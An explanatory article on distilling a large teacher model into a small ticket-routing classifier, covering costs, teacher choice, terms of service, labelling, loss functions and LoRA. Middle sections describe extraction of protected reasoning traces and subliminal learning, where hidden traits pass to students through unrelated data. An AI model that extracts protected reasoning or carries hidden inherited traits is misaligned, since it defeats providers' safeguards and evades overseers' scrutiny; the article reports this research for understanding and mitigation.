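$$u > \frac{c_{\text{full}}}{c_T}$$

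In the home-care case, Wang estimates that the teacher costs $1.90 per 1,000 decisions with prompt caching and the student costs $0.19 to $0.38 at full load, depending on the card. The student is therefore cheaper only above 10% to 20% utilisation. Without caching, the teacher costs $7.70, and the break-even point falls to between 2.5% and 5%. The estimates come from replaying past cases, since the student was not yet in production.

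If the card rents for $2 an hour, the same money would buy about 1,050 decisions from the teacher at the cached price, so the student breaks even at roughly 25,000 decisions a day. At full load, the card could handle about ten times as many, at $0.19 per 1,000.

Bursts make this harder. At the same rates, a batch of 1,000 caregivers would keep one card busy for nearly six minutes. An agency that wanted answers within 15 seconds would need more than twenty cards, which would sit idle for most of the day. It could instead rent capacity by the second, if the provider can start a server quickly enough, or run several students on the same cards.

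### Adding the cost of building and upkeep

Let *G* be the monthly rent of the card, *R* the monthly cost of retraining and rechecking the student, *F* the cost of building it and *M* the number of months in which the team wants its money back. The student pays for itself at a monthly volume of

$$V = \frac{G + R + F/M}{c_T}$$

The teacher's labels are often the cheapest part of *F*. Labeling Wang's 11,621 training examples would cost $22 at the cached price, but they needed no new calls because the teacher had already judged those cases in production. Training took about a billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb for computing needs, that is around two days on one H100, or roughly $100 at $2 an hour. Most of the money goes to the people who label a test set, study the errors and connect the student to the rest of the software.

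Suppose the student costs $10,000 to build and $1,000 a month to maintain, the card costs $1,460 a month, and the team wants to recover the building cost within a year. The monthly cost is 1,460 + 1,000 + 833 = $3,293. Dividing by $0.0019 gives a break-even volume of about 1.7 million decisions a month, or 57,000 a day. That is 23% of what the card can handle at $0.19 per 1,000, more than double the 10% needed to cover the card's rent alone. If the policy changes so often that maintenance costs $3,000 a month, the break-even volume rises to 36% of capacity. A student that only screens cases for the teacher saves even less, because the team pays for both models on every case the student passes on.

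### Owning or renting

The desk can also rent a hosted decision model, which needs no training and no GPU. Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1 cost $0.042 per million input tokens, so the bill depends almost entirely on input length. Li's requests to Jev averaged 759 tokens, or about 3 cents per 1,000 decisions. With 29,000-token inputs, like those in the home-care case, 1,000 decisions would cost about $1.22. They would cost $2.90 at the $0.10 per million that OpenAI charges for its Decisions API, which is more than the home-care teacher costs with caching.

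The table shows how many decisions a month would cost as much as one card at $2 an hour. The prices for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are the averages that Chen and colleagues paid per 1,000 requests.

| Alternative to a dedicated student | Price per 1,000 decisions | Monthly volume that costs $1,460 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10.38 | 141,000 |
| Home-care teacher, no caching | $7.70 | 190,000 |
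| Home-care teacher, with caching | $1.90 | 768,000 |
| Hosted decision model, 29,000-token inputs | $1.22 | 1.2 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.14 | 10 million |
| Hosted decision model, 759-token inputs | $0.03 | 46 million |

When a student model replaces Opus, the savings cover the cost of its GPU at under 5,000 decisions a day. When it replaces a rented decision model on short tickets, breaking even takes 46 million decisions a month, or about 17 per second around the clock, and a single GPU may not be able to handle that rate.

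Software affects the cost of owning as much as the model does. In *System1-Arena*, Qwen3.5-9B needed 36 seconds of H100 time per 1,000 requests, or 2 cents at $2 an hour. Decision-2.0-Lux-9B, a model of the same size, needed 144 seconds, or 8 cents. Jev cost 5.2 cents per 1,000 requests on the same test, so Lux would cost more than Jev even on a card that was never idle, while Qwen would be cheaper above 38% utilisation. Part of the gap between Qwen and Lux is probably due to software, because Qwen ran on vLLM, which is built to serve many requests efficiently, and Lux ran on the code its developers released. Electricity adds little to the cost for a team that already owns a card. SemIf used 22.5 joules per decision in the scheduling study, or about 6 kilowatt-hours per million decisions.

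Renting becomes less attractive when there are many possible answers, because every request has to describe all of them, whereas the student's input can be just the ticket. With a catalogue of 254 services, Jev's fee in the scheduling study was $0.38 per 1,000 correct decisions, compared with $0.12 for DeepSeek.

For a desk with four teams and short tickets, though, a rented decision model is cheaper at almost any realistic volume. The desk would need another reason to train its own, such as better accuracy on its tickets or a rule against sending customers' messages to an outside company.

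## Choosing the teacher and collecting its judgements

If a desk trains its own student because customers' messages may not leave the company, it cannot send them to a hosted teacher. It needs an open-weight teacher on machines it controls. Other desks can choose more freely, and should compare candidates on accuracy, consistency, access to probabilities and legal terms.

### Comparing candidate teachers

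Accuracy matters most, because the student will copy the teacher's mistakes. People who know the desk's rules label perhaps 300 tickets without seeing any model's answers, and each candidate teacher then labels the same tickets. With 300 tickets, a measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably distinguish teachers whose accuracy differs by 2 points.

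When candidate teachers are close in quality, the cheaper one is usually good enough. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,000 cases from each of three tasks. Averaged over the tasks, GLM 5.3 Flash closed about 54% of the gap between uninformative and perfect answers, and Claude Opus 5 closed about 61%. Opus 5 costs 33 times as much per input token and 50 times as much per output token.

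Self-agreement, the share of cases in which the teacher repeats its own answer, limits how closely any student can match it. If the teacher gives answer *i* to a certain ticket with probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{self-agreement} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad \text{best possible agreement} = \max_i p_i$$

If a teacher answers "billing" for a ticket 80% of the time and "technical" 20% of the time, it agrees with itself on 68% of repeats. A student that always answers "billing" for that ticket matches the teacher 80% of the time, which is the best any student can do. A teacher can agree with itself perfectly and still be wrong, for example by sending every tax invoice to sales. Turning off the randomness in the teacher's output can also make self-agreement look high. In that case, a better test is to list the teams it can choose from in a different order on the second request.

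With an open-weight teacher, the team can read the logit of every option. Some hosted services return probabilities for only a few likely tokens, or none at all. In that case, the team can ask the same question several times and count the answers, or have the teacher write its probabilities as text, which is less reliable. Token probabilities can also overstate the teacher's certainty when it reasons before answering. Once it has written "this is clearly a billing matter", the probability of "billing" as the next word is close to one, even if another run would have reached "technical".

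### Whether the terms allow it

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers from using output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". It makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", if these "are not distributed or made commercially available to third parties". A ticket router that the desk trains and keeps for itself closely matches the wording of the exception, so the desk doesn't have to decide whether the router competes with OpenAI's products and services.

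The exception goes back at least to OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023). It also appears in OpenAI's agreement for US government customers, which has an addendum apparently from April 2026. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer version of the general agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, so a team should check the definition of "Permitted Exception" in the version it has accepted.

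The exception no longer applies if the router is sold. OpenAI now sells its own decision service, so it would be hard to argue that a commercial general-purpose classifier doesn't compete. The case is less clear for help-desk software that uses the router internally. The vendor's customers never receive the model, but the vendor arguably makes it commercially available to them. That vendor needs legal advice or OpenAI's consent, because OpenAI may suspend it for breaking the restriction, and the agreement's usual exclusion of indirect damages would not protect it.

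Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", which includes training "competing AI models". The full clause, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, allows this only where "expressly approved by Anthropic" and has no exception for classifiers. Whether a customer may train a small classifier on Claude's judgements therefore depends on what "competing" means. Read narrowly, the word would not cover a router for one desk's tickets, since Anthropic sells no such product, but a broad reading would cover it because it replaces calls to Claude that the desk would otherwise pay for. The narrow reading seems more natural, since the broad one would forbid almost any useful model, but a customer could be certain only with Anthropic's approval. Anthropic's consumer terms are worded more broadly, and their examples of competing use include training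 "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", so employees should not label tickets through personal subscriptions.

Open-weight teachers under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence avoid these questions, because neither licence restricts how people use a model's outputs. Some developers write their own licences, which may restrict this use. Many developers have trained on closed models' outputs anyway. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a researcher who works on the open Olmo models, reports that Olmo learned from both open and closed teachers, and calls distillation from closed services a long-standing grey area.

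### Ordinary labelling and capability extraction

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defined adversarial distillation as the "systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning" to train or improve another model. The campaign's operators wanted the reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, addresses "capability extraction", in which outsiders use a model's outputs to reproduce its abilities.

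The November statement also focuses on reasoning, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on summaries. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

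A support desk's project is much smaller. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions, aiming to build rival general models. The desk needs perhaps 10,000 answers, each naming one of four teams, and these reveal little about how the teacher reasons or writes. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of the leading AI developers, accepts authorised distillation for smaller or specialised models. CNAS (2026), a think tank, points out that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. But OpenAI's definition depends on permission and has no minimum size, so a small project still needs to comply with the terms.

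A desk that wants to train on a hosted teacher's reasoning may receive only a summary of it, because providers guard against extraction. Providers could also alter the reasoning traces. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to do this so that students trained on the traces do markedly worse at mathematics problems, while the teacher's accuracy stays the same. This should have little effect on a student trained only on final answers.

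### Where the cases come from

Recorded production cases are the best default because they contain the spelling mistakes, forwarded threads and mixture of topics that the student will have to process. They leave out products that don't exist yet and anything an older filter removed before logging. Stored tickets may also include information added after they arrived. If a colleague later added the note "refunded by billing", the student will learn to rely on a note that no new ticket has.

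Public datasets are useful for trying out the software before the desk has enough of its own tickets. Their categories follow another organisation's policy, so the teacher has to relabel them under the desk's rules. The teacher may also have been trained on the published answers, in which case its accuracy on these datasets is weak evidence of its accuracy on private tickets.

Synthetic cases can fill known gaps, such as a product that launches next month, but they contain only what someone thought to ask for. A model told to write an email about a hacked account will usually state the problem clearly, whereas a real customer might mention it in the fourth paragraph of a complaint about delivery. The instruction isn't a dependable label, because an email intended to be about billing can come out as a technical question, so the teacher should judge the finished text without seeing the instruction.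 Synthetic cases also don't show how common each kind of case is, because the team decides how many of each to make.

### Adding rare and borderline cases

Reports of hacked accounts might make up 1% of tickets, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 100. The team can add more of these reports, but their effect on the student's probabilities depends on how the team selects them.

Selecting extra tickets by their text, for example those containing "hacked" or "password", doesn't change the right answer for any given ticket, so a student with enough data can still learn correct probabilities. But it changes averages over the training set, and a small student may become better at the over-sampled tickets and worse at ordinary ones. Weighting each ticket by one over its chance of selection restores the original mixture.

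Selecting by label is riskier because it shifts the probabilities themselves. Say the teacher has already labelled 100,000 tickets, and the team keeps all 1,000 reports of hacked accounts but only one in eleven of the other 99,000. Hacked accounts now make up 10% of the training set. If $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the shares of positive and negative cases that the team kept, the correction is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{r_-}{r_+}$$

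where *q* is the student's probability and *p* the corrected one. Here $r_-/r_+$ is 1/11, so when the student returns 0.5, the corrected probability is 1/12, or about 8%. A team that forgot the correction would treat an 8% chance as an even one.

Selecting borderline tickets can cause a similar problem. A convenient way to find them is to ask the teacher about each ticket twice and keep those on which its answers differ. But if the teacher would answer "billing" 80% of the time for a ticket kept this way, the ticket still has one vote for billing and one against, so it looks evenly split. To avoid this, the team can discard those two answers after choosing the tickets and collect new answers, or it can instead choose tickets on which a small general decision model is unsure.

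### Labelling each case

Asking the teacher several times reduces random errors. In the 80–20 example, a single answer is "technical" 20% of the time, but a majority of three is "technical" only 10.4% of the time. This takes three calls per ticket, which could instead label three different tickets. The student also averages out some of the random errors, because it learns the proportions of labels across many similar tickets. For a teacher with 97% self-agreement, labelling more tickets is therefore likely to be a better use of the calls. If the team collects several answers per ticket, it should keep their proportions as a soft label, since a majority vote discards the information that the ticket was doubtful.

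Letting the teacher reason before it answers can improve the labels, as it improved Qwen3.8-27B's answers in *System1-Arena*. The student can benefit if the reasoning helps the teacher notice something in the ticket, such as a refund request buried in a long thread. But if the right answer depends on a multi-step calculation, a student that answers in a single forward pass may be unable to learn it, however good the labels are.

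Many teams then filter the labels. One method keeps only cases where the teacher's answer matches a known outcome. This removes mistakes, but it also removes difficult cases and can make the student overconfident. For example, a certain kind of ticket might belong to billing 70% of the time and to technical 30% of the time, with nothing in the text to tell them apart. If the teacher always answers "billing", the filter discards the 30%, and the student learns that such tickets always belong to billing. If the known outcome is trustworthy, it is better to keep the case and use the outcome as the label.

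A policy check tests the teacher's answers against written rules, such as no refunds after 30 days, so it misses errors that the rules don't cover. Dropping the examples that fail leaves gaps in the training data around those rules, so it is better to correct their labels. If code can apply a rule reliably, the live system can run that code, and the student doesn't have to learn the rule.

### What five million tokens can buy

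*Agent in a Bottle* mainly tests whether AI agents can build efficient solutions for huge, repetitive workloads. The agents received between 2.6 and 5.6 million unlabelled cases per task and had to answer all of them within ten hours and 5 million tokens. Output tokens counted double, and cached input tokens counted as a tenth. The agents could train a small model, write a program or use any other method within these limits.

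For comparison, Sonthalia and colleagues spent the same 5 million tokens on plain distillation. GLM 5.3 Flash labelled randomly chosen cases until the budget ran out. They then trained two small students, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, on the labels with standard settings and no tuning.

| Task | Labels | Tokens per label |
|---|---|---|
| Extract an attribute from a product listing | 12,765 | 392 |
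| Judge how well a product fits a search | 9,412 | 531 |
| Detect text written by a language model | 6,567 | 761 |

Each set of labels cost roughly a dollar at list prices and would have cost at least $25 with Opus 5. An extra 500 tokens of reasoning per case would have cut the number of product-search labels the same budget could buy from 9,412 to about 3,300. Random sampling also left few examples of rare answers, since an answer that applies to 3% of cases would get about 280 of the 9,412 labels.

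The better of the two students beat 31 of the 60 agent runs, and both students beat 21 of them. That is a good result for an untuned script, but some of the agents were easy to beat. Eight runs used up the budget without delivering their answers. In one, GPT 5.6 Sol wrote that it should monitor the budget, then started a script to label thousands of cases and ran out of budget soon afterwards. A hard spending limit inside the labelling script would prevent this.

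The successful agents give a better idea of what the budget allows. On product search, Opus 5's solutions averaged 0.499 on macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the four possible answers, at a cost of $26. Asking Opus 5 about every pair would have scored about 0.609 and cost an estimated $17,273, while Jev would have scored about 0.531 for $105. Only 6 of the 60 runs scored at least 95% as high as the same model answering case by case. The experiment did not vary the teacher, the number of labels or the number of answers per case, so it can't show how best to divide a labelling budget.

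### What else passes to the student

Random errors in the labels partly cancel out, so a student can be more accurate than a teacher whose errors are mostly random, but it will learn the teacher's systematic errors. If a teacher rates complaints in broken English as less urgent than the same complaints in fluent English, the student will learn to do the same, and more labels from that teacher will only reinforce the pattern. The team can look for such errors by comparing the teacher's mistakes on human-labelled tickets across languages, products and types of customer.

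A student can also inherit a teacher's traits from data that appears unrelated to them, which is called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a language model favour owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before, although the data never mentioned them. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers argued theoretically that if both networks start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs makes it more like the teacher in general.

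In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that subliminal learning does not require the teacher and student to share starting weights, although the effect was strongest when they were the same model. They repeated the number experiment with small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

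| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

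The rise is in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. Sharing only the starting weights strengthened the effect in Pythia but not in OLMo, where pairs with the same starting weights and different training text did no better than pairs that shared neither. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings to see whether transfer could happen at all, so the percentages don't predict how often it would occur in an ordinary project. Most runs with unrelated models did not exceed the controls, though the largest rise between Pythia models with different weights and data order was 61 points.

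Soft labels transferred the preference more consistently and with less training. In that experiment, the student wrote ordinary text that didn't mention the animal, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. A few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts. Removing animal names from the training calculation sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model.

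These students were language models that could name any animal, whereas a ticket router can only choose from a list of teams. The closest evidence for classifiers is a digit-recognition experiment by Cloud and colleagues. Their student was trained on images of random noise to copy teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It learned to recognise more than half of the digits, but only when it shared the teacher's starting weights. A hard label with four options carries at most two bits of information, so it leaves much less room for a hidden trait than a page of text or a full set of token probabilities. On this evidence, a desk has most reason for care if it uses the same open-weight model as teacher and student and trains on soft labels, especially if someone has already fine-tuned that model for another purpose. Starting the student from a different model family would reduce the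 risk, with little drawback if the two perform equally well.

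## Training the student

Once the tickets have labels, the team needs a loss, a number that measures how far the student's answers are from those labels. Training computes the loss on a small batch of tickets, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The team also has to decide how to read an answer out of the network and which parameters to change.

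### The distillation loss

The usual loss for a hard label is cross-entropy. For one ticket, it equals $-\log q_y$, where $q_y$ is the student's probability for the labelled team. The loss is about 0.1 if the student gives that team a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1.

For a soft label, the loss compares the student's whole distribution *q* with the teacher's distribution *p*. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match:

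$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Hinton and colleagues, whose 2015 paper named the method, added a temperature *T* that divides every logit before the softmax. With teacher logits $v_i$ and student logits $z_i$, the probabilities become

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and the combined loss is

$$L = -\lambda \log q_y^{(1)} + (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,D\big(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\big)$$

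where λ is the weight of the hard label. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the hard label had much the smaller weight. Their hard labels were known correct answers, so they could pull the student away from the teacher's mistakes. If the desk's hard label is just the teacher's top choice, it adds no information and mostly makes the student more certain.

Suppose the teacher's logits for a ticket are 4 for billing, 2 for technical and 0 for sales. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At temperature 2 they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The hard label is "billing" in both cases, but the soft labels also show that technical is the runner-up, well ahead of sales, which suggests the ticket is close to the boundary between billing and technical. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives this extra information as the main reason for using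 soft labels.

The higher temperature adds no information, since either set of probabilities can be calculated from the other. It makes the loss more sensitive to the less likely answers. Take a student whose logits are 4, 0 and 2, so that it has the right top answer but has technical and sales the wrong way round. Training moves each logit against its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that logit. For a hard label the gradient is $q_i - y_i$, as *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) sets out, where $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled team and 0 for the others. A hard label therefore pushes both technical and sales down, and never tells the student that technical should be higher than sales. For the soft label the gradient is

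$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\big(q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)}\big)$$

which is negative for technical, so training raises that logit.

This gradient also explains the factor of $T^2$. When *T* is large compared with the logits, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$. If the logits for each ticket average zero over *N* answers, then $q_i^{(T)} \approx (1 + z_i/T)/N$, and likewise for the teacher. Substituting gives

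$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{N\,T^2}$$

One factor of *T* comes from dividing the logits and the other from the flatter probabilities. Multiplying by $T^2$ cancels both, so a developer can try different temperatures without the hard label taking over. For the technical logit in the example, the numbers are:

| Temperature | Gradient | Gradient × T² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.101 | −0.101 |
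| 2 | −0.077 | −0.309 |
| 5 | −0.021 | −0.521 |
| 20 | −0.0016 | −0.632 |

When the temperature rises from 5 to 20, the unscaled gradient shrinks thirteenfold, while the scaled gradient grows by a fifth. But when it rises from 1 to 2, the scaled gradient triples. Scaling is therefore only an approximate correction at low temperatures, and a team that changes the temperature in that range should also retune λ.

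In the original experiments on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on hard labels made 146. Adding soft labels, the large network's probabilities at temperature 20, cut the smaller network's errors to 74. A much smaller student, with 30 units in each layer, did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. It was too small to match the teacher fully, and a very high temperature probably made it use capacity on answers that hardly mattered.

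### Reading out the answer

An encoder such as BERT turns the ticket into a vector *h*, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. A classification head multiplies *h* by a matrix with one row per team to get the logits. The rows usually start as random numbers, so the model cannot route tickets until it has trained on labelled examples. This training allows the input to be just the ticket and the model to be small.

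A language model already has a matrix like this, with one row for every token in its vocabulary. For a prompt with lettered options, the software needs only the rows for those letters. With $w_k$ as the row for letter *k*, and *h* as the vector at the last position of the prompt, the probability of option *k* out of *K* is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(w_j \cdot h)}$$

This works before any training. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports that ignoring the rest of the vocabulary loses little, since every model tested put, on average, over 99.4% of its next-token probability on the available letters.

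Their letter readout handles at most 16 options. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) avoid such a limit by numbering the options in square brackets. To score option 12, for example, they multiply the probabilities of the tokens in "12" and the closing bracket. The bracket distinguishes option 1 from option 12. Even with 150 options, this takes one to three short steps after the model has read the prompt.

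The model could also write its answer as text, but this doesn't make it more accurate. Li and Wagle compared written answers with the number readout on an untrained Qwen3.5-4B. Both scored 81.4% on the 231 public questions of JevBench, a leaderboard for decision models. On the 77 banking intents, the number readout scored 69.0% and written answers 68.5%.

For very small language models, a new head may be slightly better than letters. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) trained Qwen3 models of four sizes separately on each of five multiple-choice datasets, using the published correct answers rather than a teacher's. At 0.6 billion parameters, the head scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher than letters on four of the datasets. At 4 and 8 billion, the two did not differ significantly. Their head scores each candidate answer in a separate pass, though, so this is only indirect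 evidence about a router that scores all the teams at once.

Their results also show how much it matters to use the same readout in training and in production. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the head scored 90.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely next event. The same model scored 59.2% when read through its original output layer.

A desk with four settled teams and thousands of labelled tickets can reasonably start with an encoder and a head. The letter readout suits a desk with only a few hundred labels, because the model already gives usable answers before training.

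### LoRA

Changing every parameter of a language model takes a lot of memory, because the usual training algorithm stores extra numbers for each parameter it changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace a weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W_0$ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is small, and α is a constant that scales the change. *B* starts at zero and *A* starts with random numbers, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves as before. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 32, *A* and *B* together have 262,144, or 1.6% as many.

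LoRA is based on a guess that adapting a model to a task requires only a simple change to each matrix, and the results largely support this. On a set of language-understanding tasks, Hu and colleagues got an average score of 87.2 when they trained 0.3 million parameters of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, compared with 86.4 when all 125 million were trained. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

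After training, the team can add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and store the result, so the student runs as fast as the original model. An older method, which inserts small extra layers, made GPT-2 21% to 30% slower on single short inputs. The team can also keep the added matrices separate, which is somewhat slower but lets several students share a base model. A support desk with students for routing, urgency and refunds could then hold one copy of the base model and three small sets of matrices on a single GPU.

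### The Jeff recipe

Geuter and colleagues released Jeff 1.1, a family of open general decision models, along with the code and training data. A team could follow nearly the same steps to train a student for a single task on its own tickets.

The training data, DecisionBank, contains 261,561 questions with fixed options. Most targets come partly or wholly from a teacher model, Qwen3.8-27B, which reasons about each question twice. Its two answers are then averaged.

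| Part of DecisionBank | Questions | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets and some custom questions | 163,732 | Half dataset label, half teacher |
| Datasets with several human votes per question | 9,168 | Half votes, half teacher |
| Questions written by language models | 60,219 | Teacher |
| Questions generated by code | 28,442 | Exact answer or probabilities |

If a dataset's label is "billing" and the teacher's average is 0.7 for billing and 0.3 for technical, averaging the two gives a target of 0.85 for billing and 0.15 for technical. This reduces the effect of a wrong label but still gives the label half the weight. Questions written by language models have no separate label, and the recipe keeps only those on which the model reaches the intended answer when it reasons.

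The model reads each question as a prompt with lettered options, with reasoning turned off. The recipe adds rank-32 LoRA matrices (α = 64) throughout the network. It also trains a correction to the letter rows, initialized at zero so that training starts from the ordinary letter readout. The loss is cross-entropy against the soft target at temperature 1, so it needs no factor of $T^2$.

The options appear in a new random order each time a question comes up, which discourages the model from favouring a particular letter. Urgency levels and other ordered scales keep their order. One run has 1,500 steps of 65,536 tokens, or about 98 million tokens, roughly a tenth of what Wang's home-care student needed. The developers do three runs with different random seeds and average the resulting weights into a single model, which takes no more computation to use than a model from one run.

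After training, the released software also rescales the probabilities, moves middling yes/no answers closer to yes or no, and can run a brief reasoning step when a first answer is doubtful.

### What the training achieved

Geuter and colleagues tested the models on OpenDecisions, their own set of 2,352 questions. Its Capability score is the average of two scores out of 100, one for accuracy beyond guessing and one for calibration. They also measured plain accuracy on seven public datasets kept out of the training data.

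| Model | Capability before | Capability after | Public accuracy before (%) | Public accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0 | 86.8 | 88.3 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 75.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.6 | 79.3 | 76.8 | 85.0 |
| Jev 1.13 | – | 80.1 | – | 88.0 |

Training took Gemma 4 31B from roughly level with Jev to nearly nine points ahead on OpenDecisions. On the public datasets, only the 4-billion-parameter model improved much. The averages for these datasets somewhat understate the trained models' performance, because a dataset with just 56 questions counts as much as one with 7,800. All four models improved on the larger dataset, the smallest by 5.5 points and the other three by at most 1.2.

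OpenDecisions may overstate the recipe's benefit. Some training settings were chosen by their scores on it, and the teacher was one of three models that checked its labels. One program wrote both a quarter of its questions and the 28,442 code-generated training questions. Leaving those training questions out lowered Gemma 4 31B's score by 1.8 points, so they explain only part of the gain. Jeff also did well on the official JevBench leaderboard, where its largest model scored 85.9 and Jev scored 77.1, although Jeff's entry used reasoning on a few questions.

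The researchers then changed one part of the recipe at a time, using an earlier version, Jeff 1.0, which trained for 400 steps on different data.

| Version of the recipe, with Gemma 4 31B | Capability |
|---|---|
| Complete recipe, average of three runs | 84.4 |
| No training | 79.6 |
| Train only the head | 78.9 |
| Train only the LoRA matrices | 84.9 |
| LoRA rank 16 | 84.7 |
| LoRA rank 128 | 84.9 |
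| Leave out questions labelled by teachers | 82.5 |
| Hard labels in place of soft ones | 84.1 |
| Start from Gemma before instruction tuning | 70.3 |

Most of these differences have a margin of error of two to three points. Changing the network beneath the head clearly matters, and so does starting from a model that has already learned to follow instructions. The rank hardly matters, so a team can begin with a small one.

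The result for hard labels may understate the harm they do. Only 117,783 of the 417,825 questions in the earlier training data had soft labels, so the change affected at most 28% of them. The researchers also rescaled the probabilities after training, which could hide some overconfidence that hard labels had caused. A desk that has soft labels should still use them, but one whose teacher returns only a team name is probably not losing much.

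Geuter and colleagues also tried several more elaborate losses designed to improve calibration, including one modelled on TypeSafe AI's description of Jev's training, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. After rescaling, none was clearly better calibrated than cross-entropy. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy kept rising up to 2,400 training steps, but its calibration was best at 1,500, so a team that watches only accuracy may stop training too late.

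The most relevant results for a student with one task are those for narrow tasks and small models. Li and Wagle trained on human labels that included the 77 banking intents. Accuracy on those intents rose from 22.2% to 60.5% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, and from 69.0% to 75.2% for Qwen3.5-4B. When they trained the larger model on intent data alone, it gained 7.7 points on banking and lost 6.5 on JevBench. That loss would be a serious fault in a general decision model, but it is usually acceptable in a ticket router, which has only one task.

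### Moving reasoning into a single pass

Jeff, the student, is trained to produce in one pass the answers that its teacher reached after hundreds of tokens of reasoning. How well this can work depends on what the reasoning contributed to the answers.

An earlier approach also trained the student to reproduce the reasoning. In *Distilling step-by-step*, Hsieh and Lee (2023) had PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, write a short rationale for each answer. They then trained a small model both to give the label and to write the rationale, with a prefix in the input marking the task, so that in use it could give just the label. On ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, a model with 770 million parameters trained on 80% of the data beat PaLM. However, PaLM had seen only a few examples in its prompt, so the comparison partly measures the value of training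 for the task.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) left the reasoning out of the training data. They used Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. For each task, they ran the model on unlabeled questions using a slow method, such as rephrasing the question first or writing out steps. They kept answers that stayed the same over repeated runs or when the order of the options changed, and trained the model to give those answers directly.

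| Task | Before training (%) | Slow method (%) | Direct answer after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of several words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Follow a series of coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Answer trivia despite a misleading hint | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Pick the reply that people preferred | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| Solve mathematical word problems | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

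The trained model sometimes beat the slow method because the filter removed many of the slow method's random errors. Some of the improvement came from training on the task itself. On the last-letter task, training on the model's own filtered direct answers, without using the slow method, raised accuracy to 69.5%.

The student failed most clearly at mathematics, where it learned nothing useful. About 57% of the 7,461 training answers were right, so bad labels cannot be the main reason. The student couldn't get from a problem to its answer without writing out the steps.

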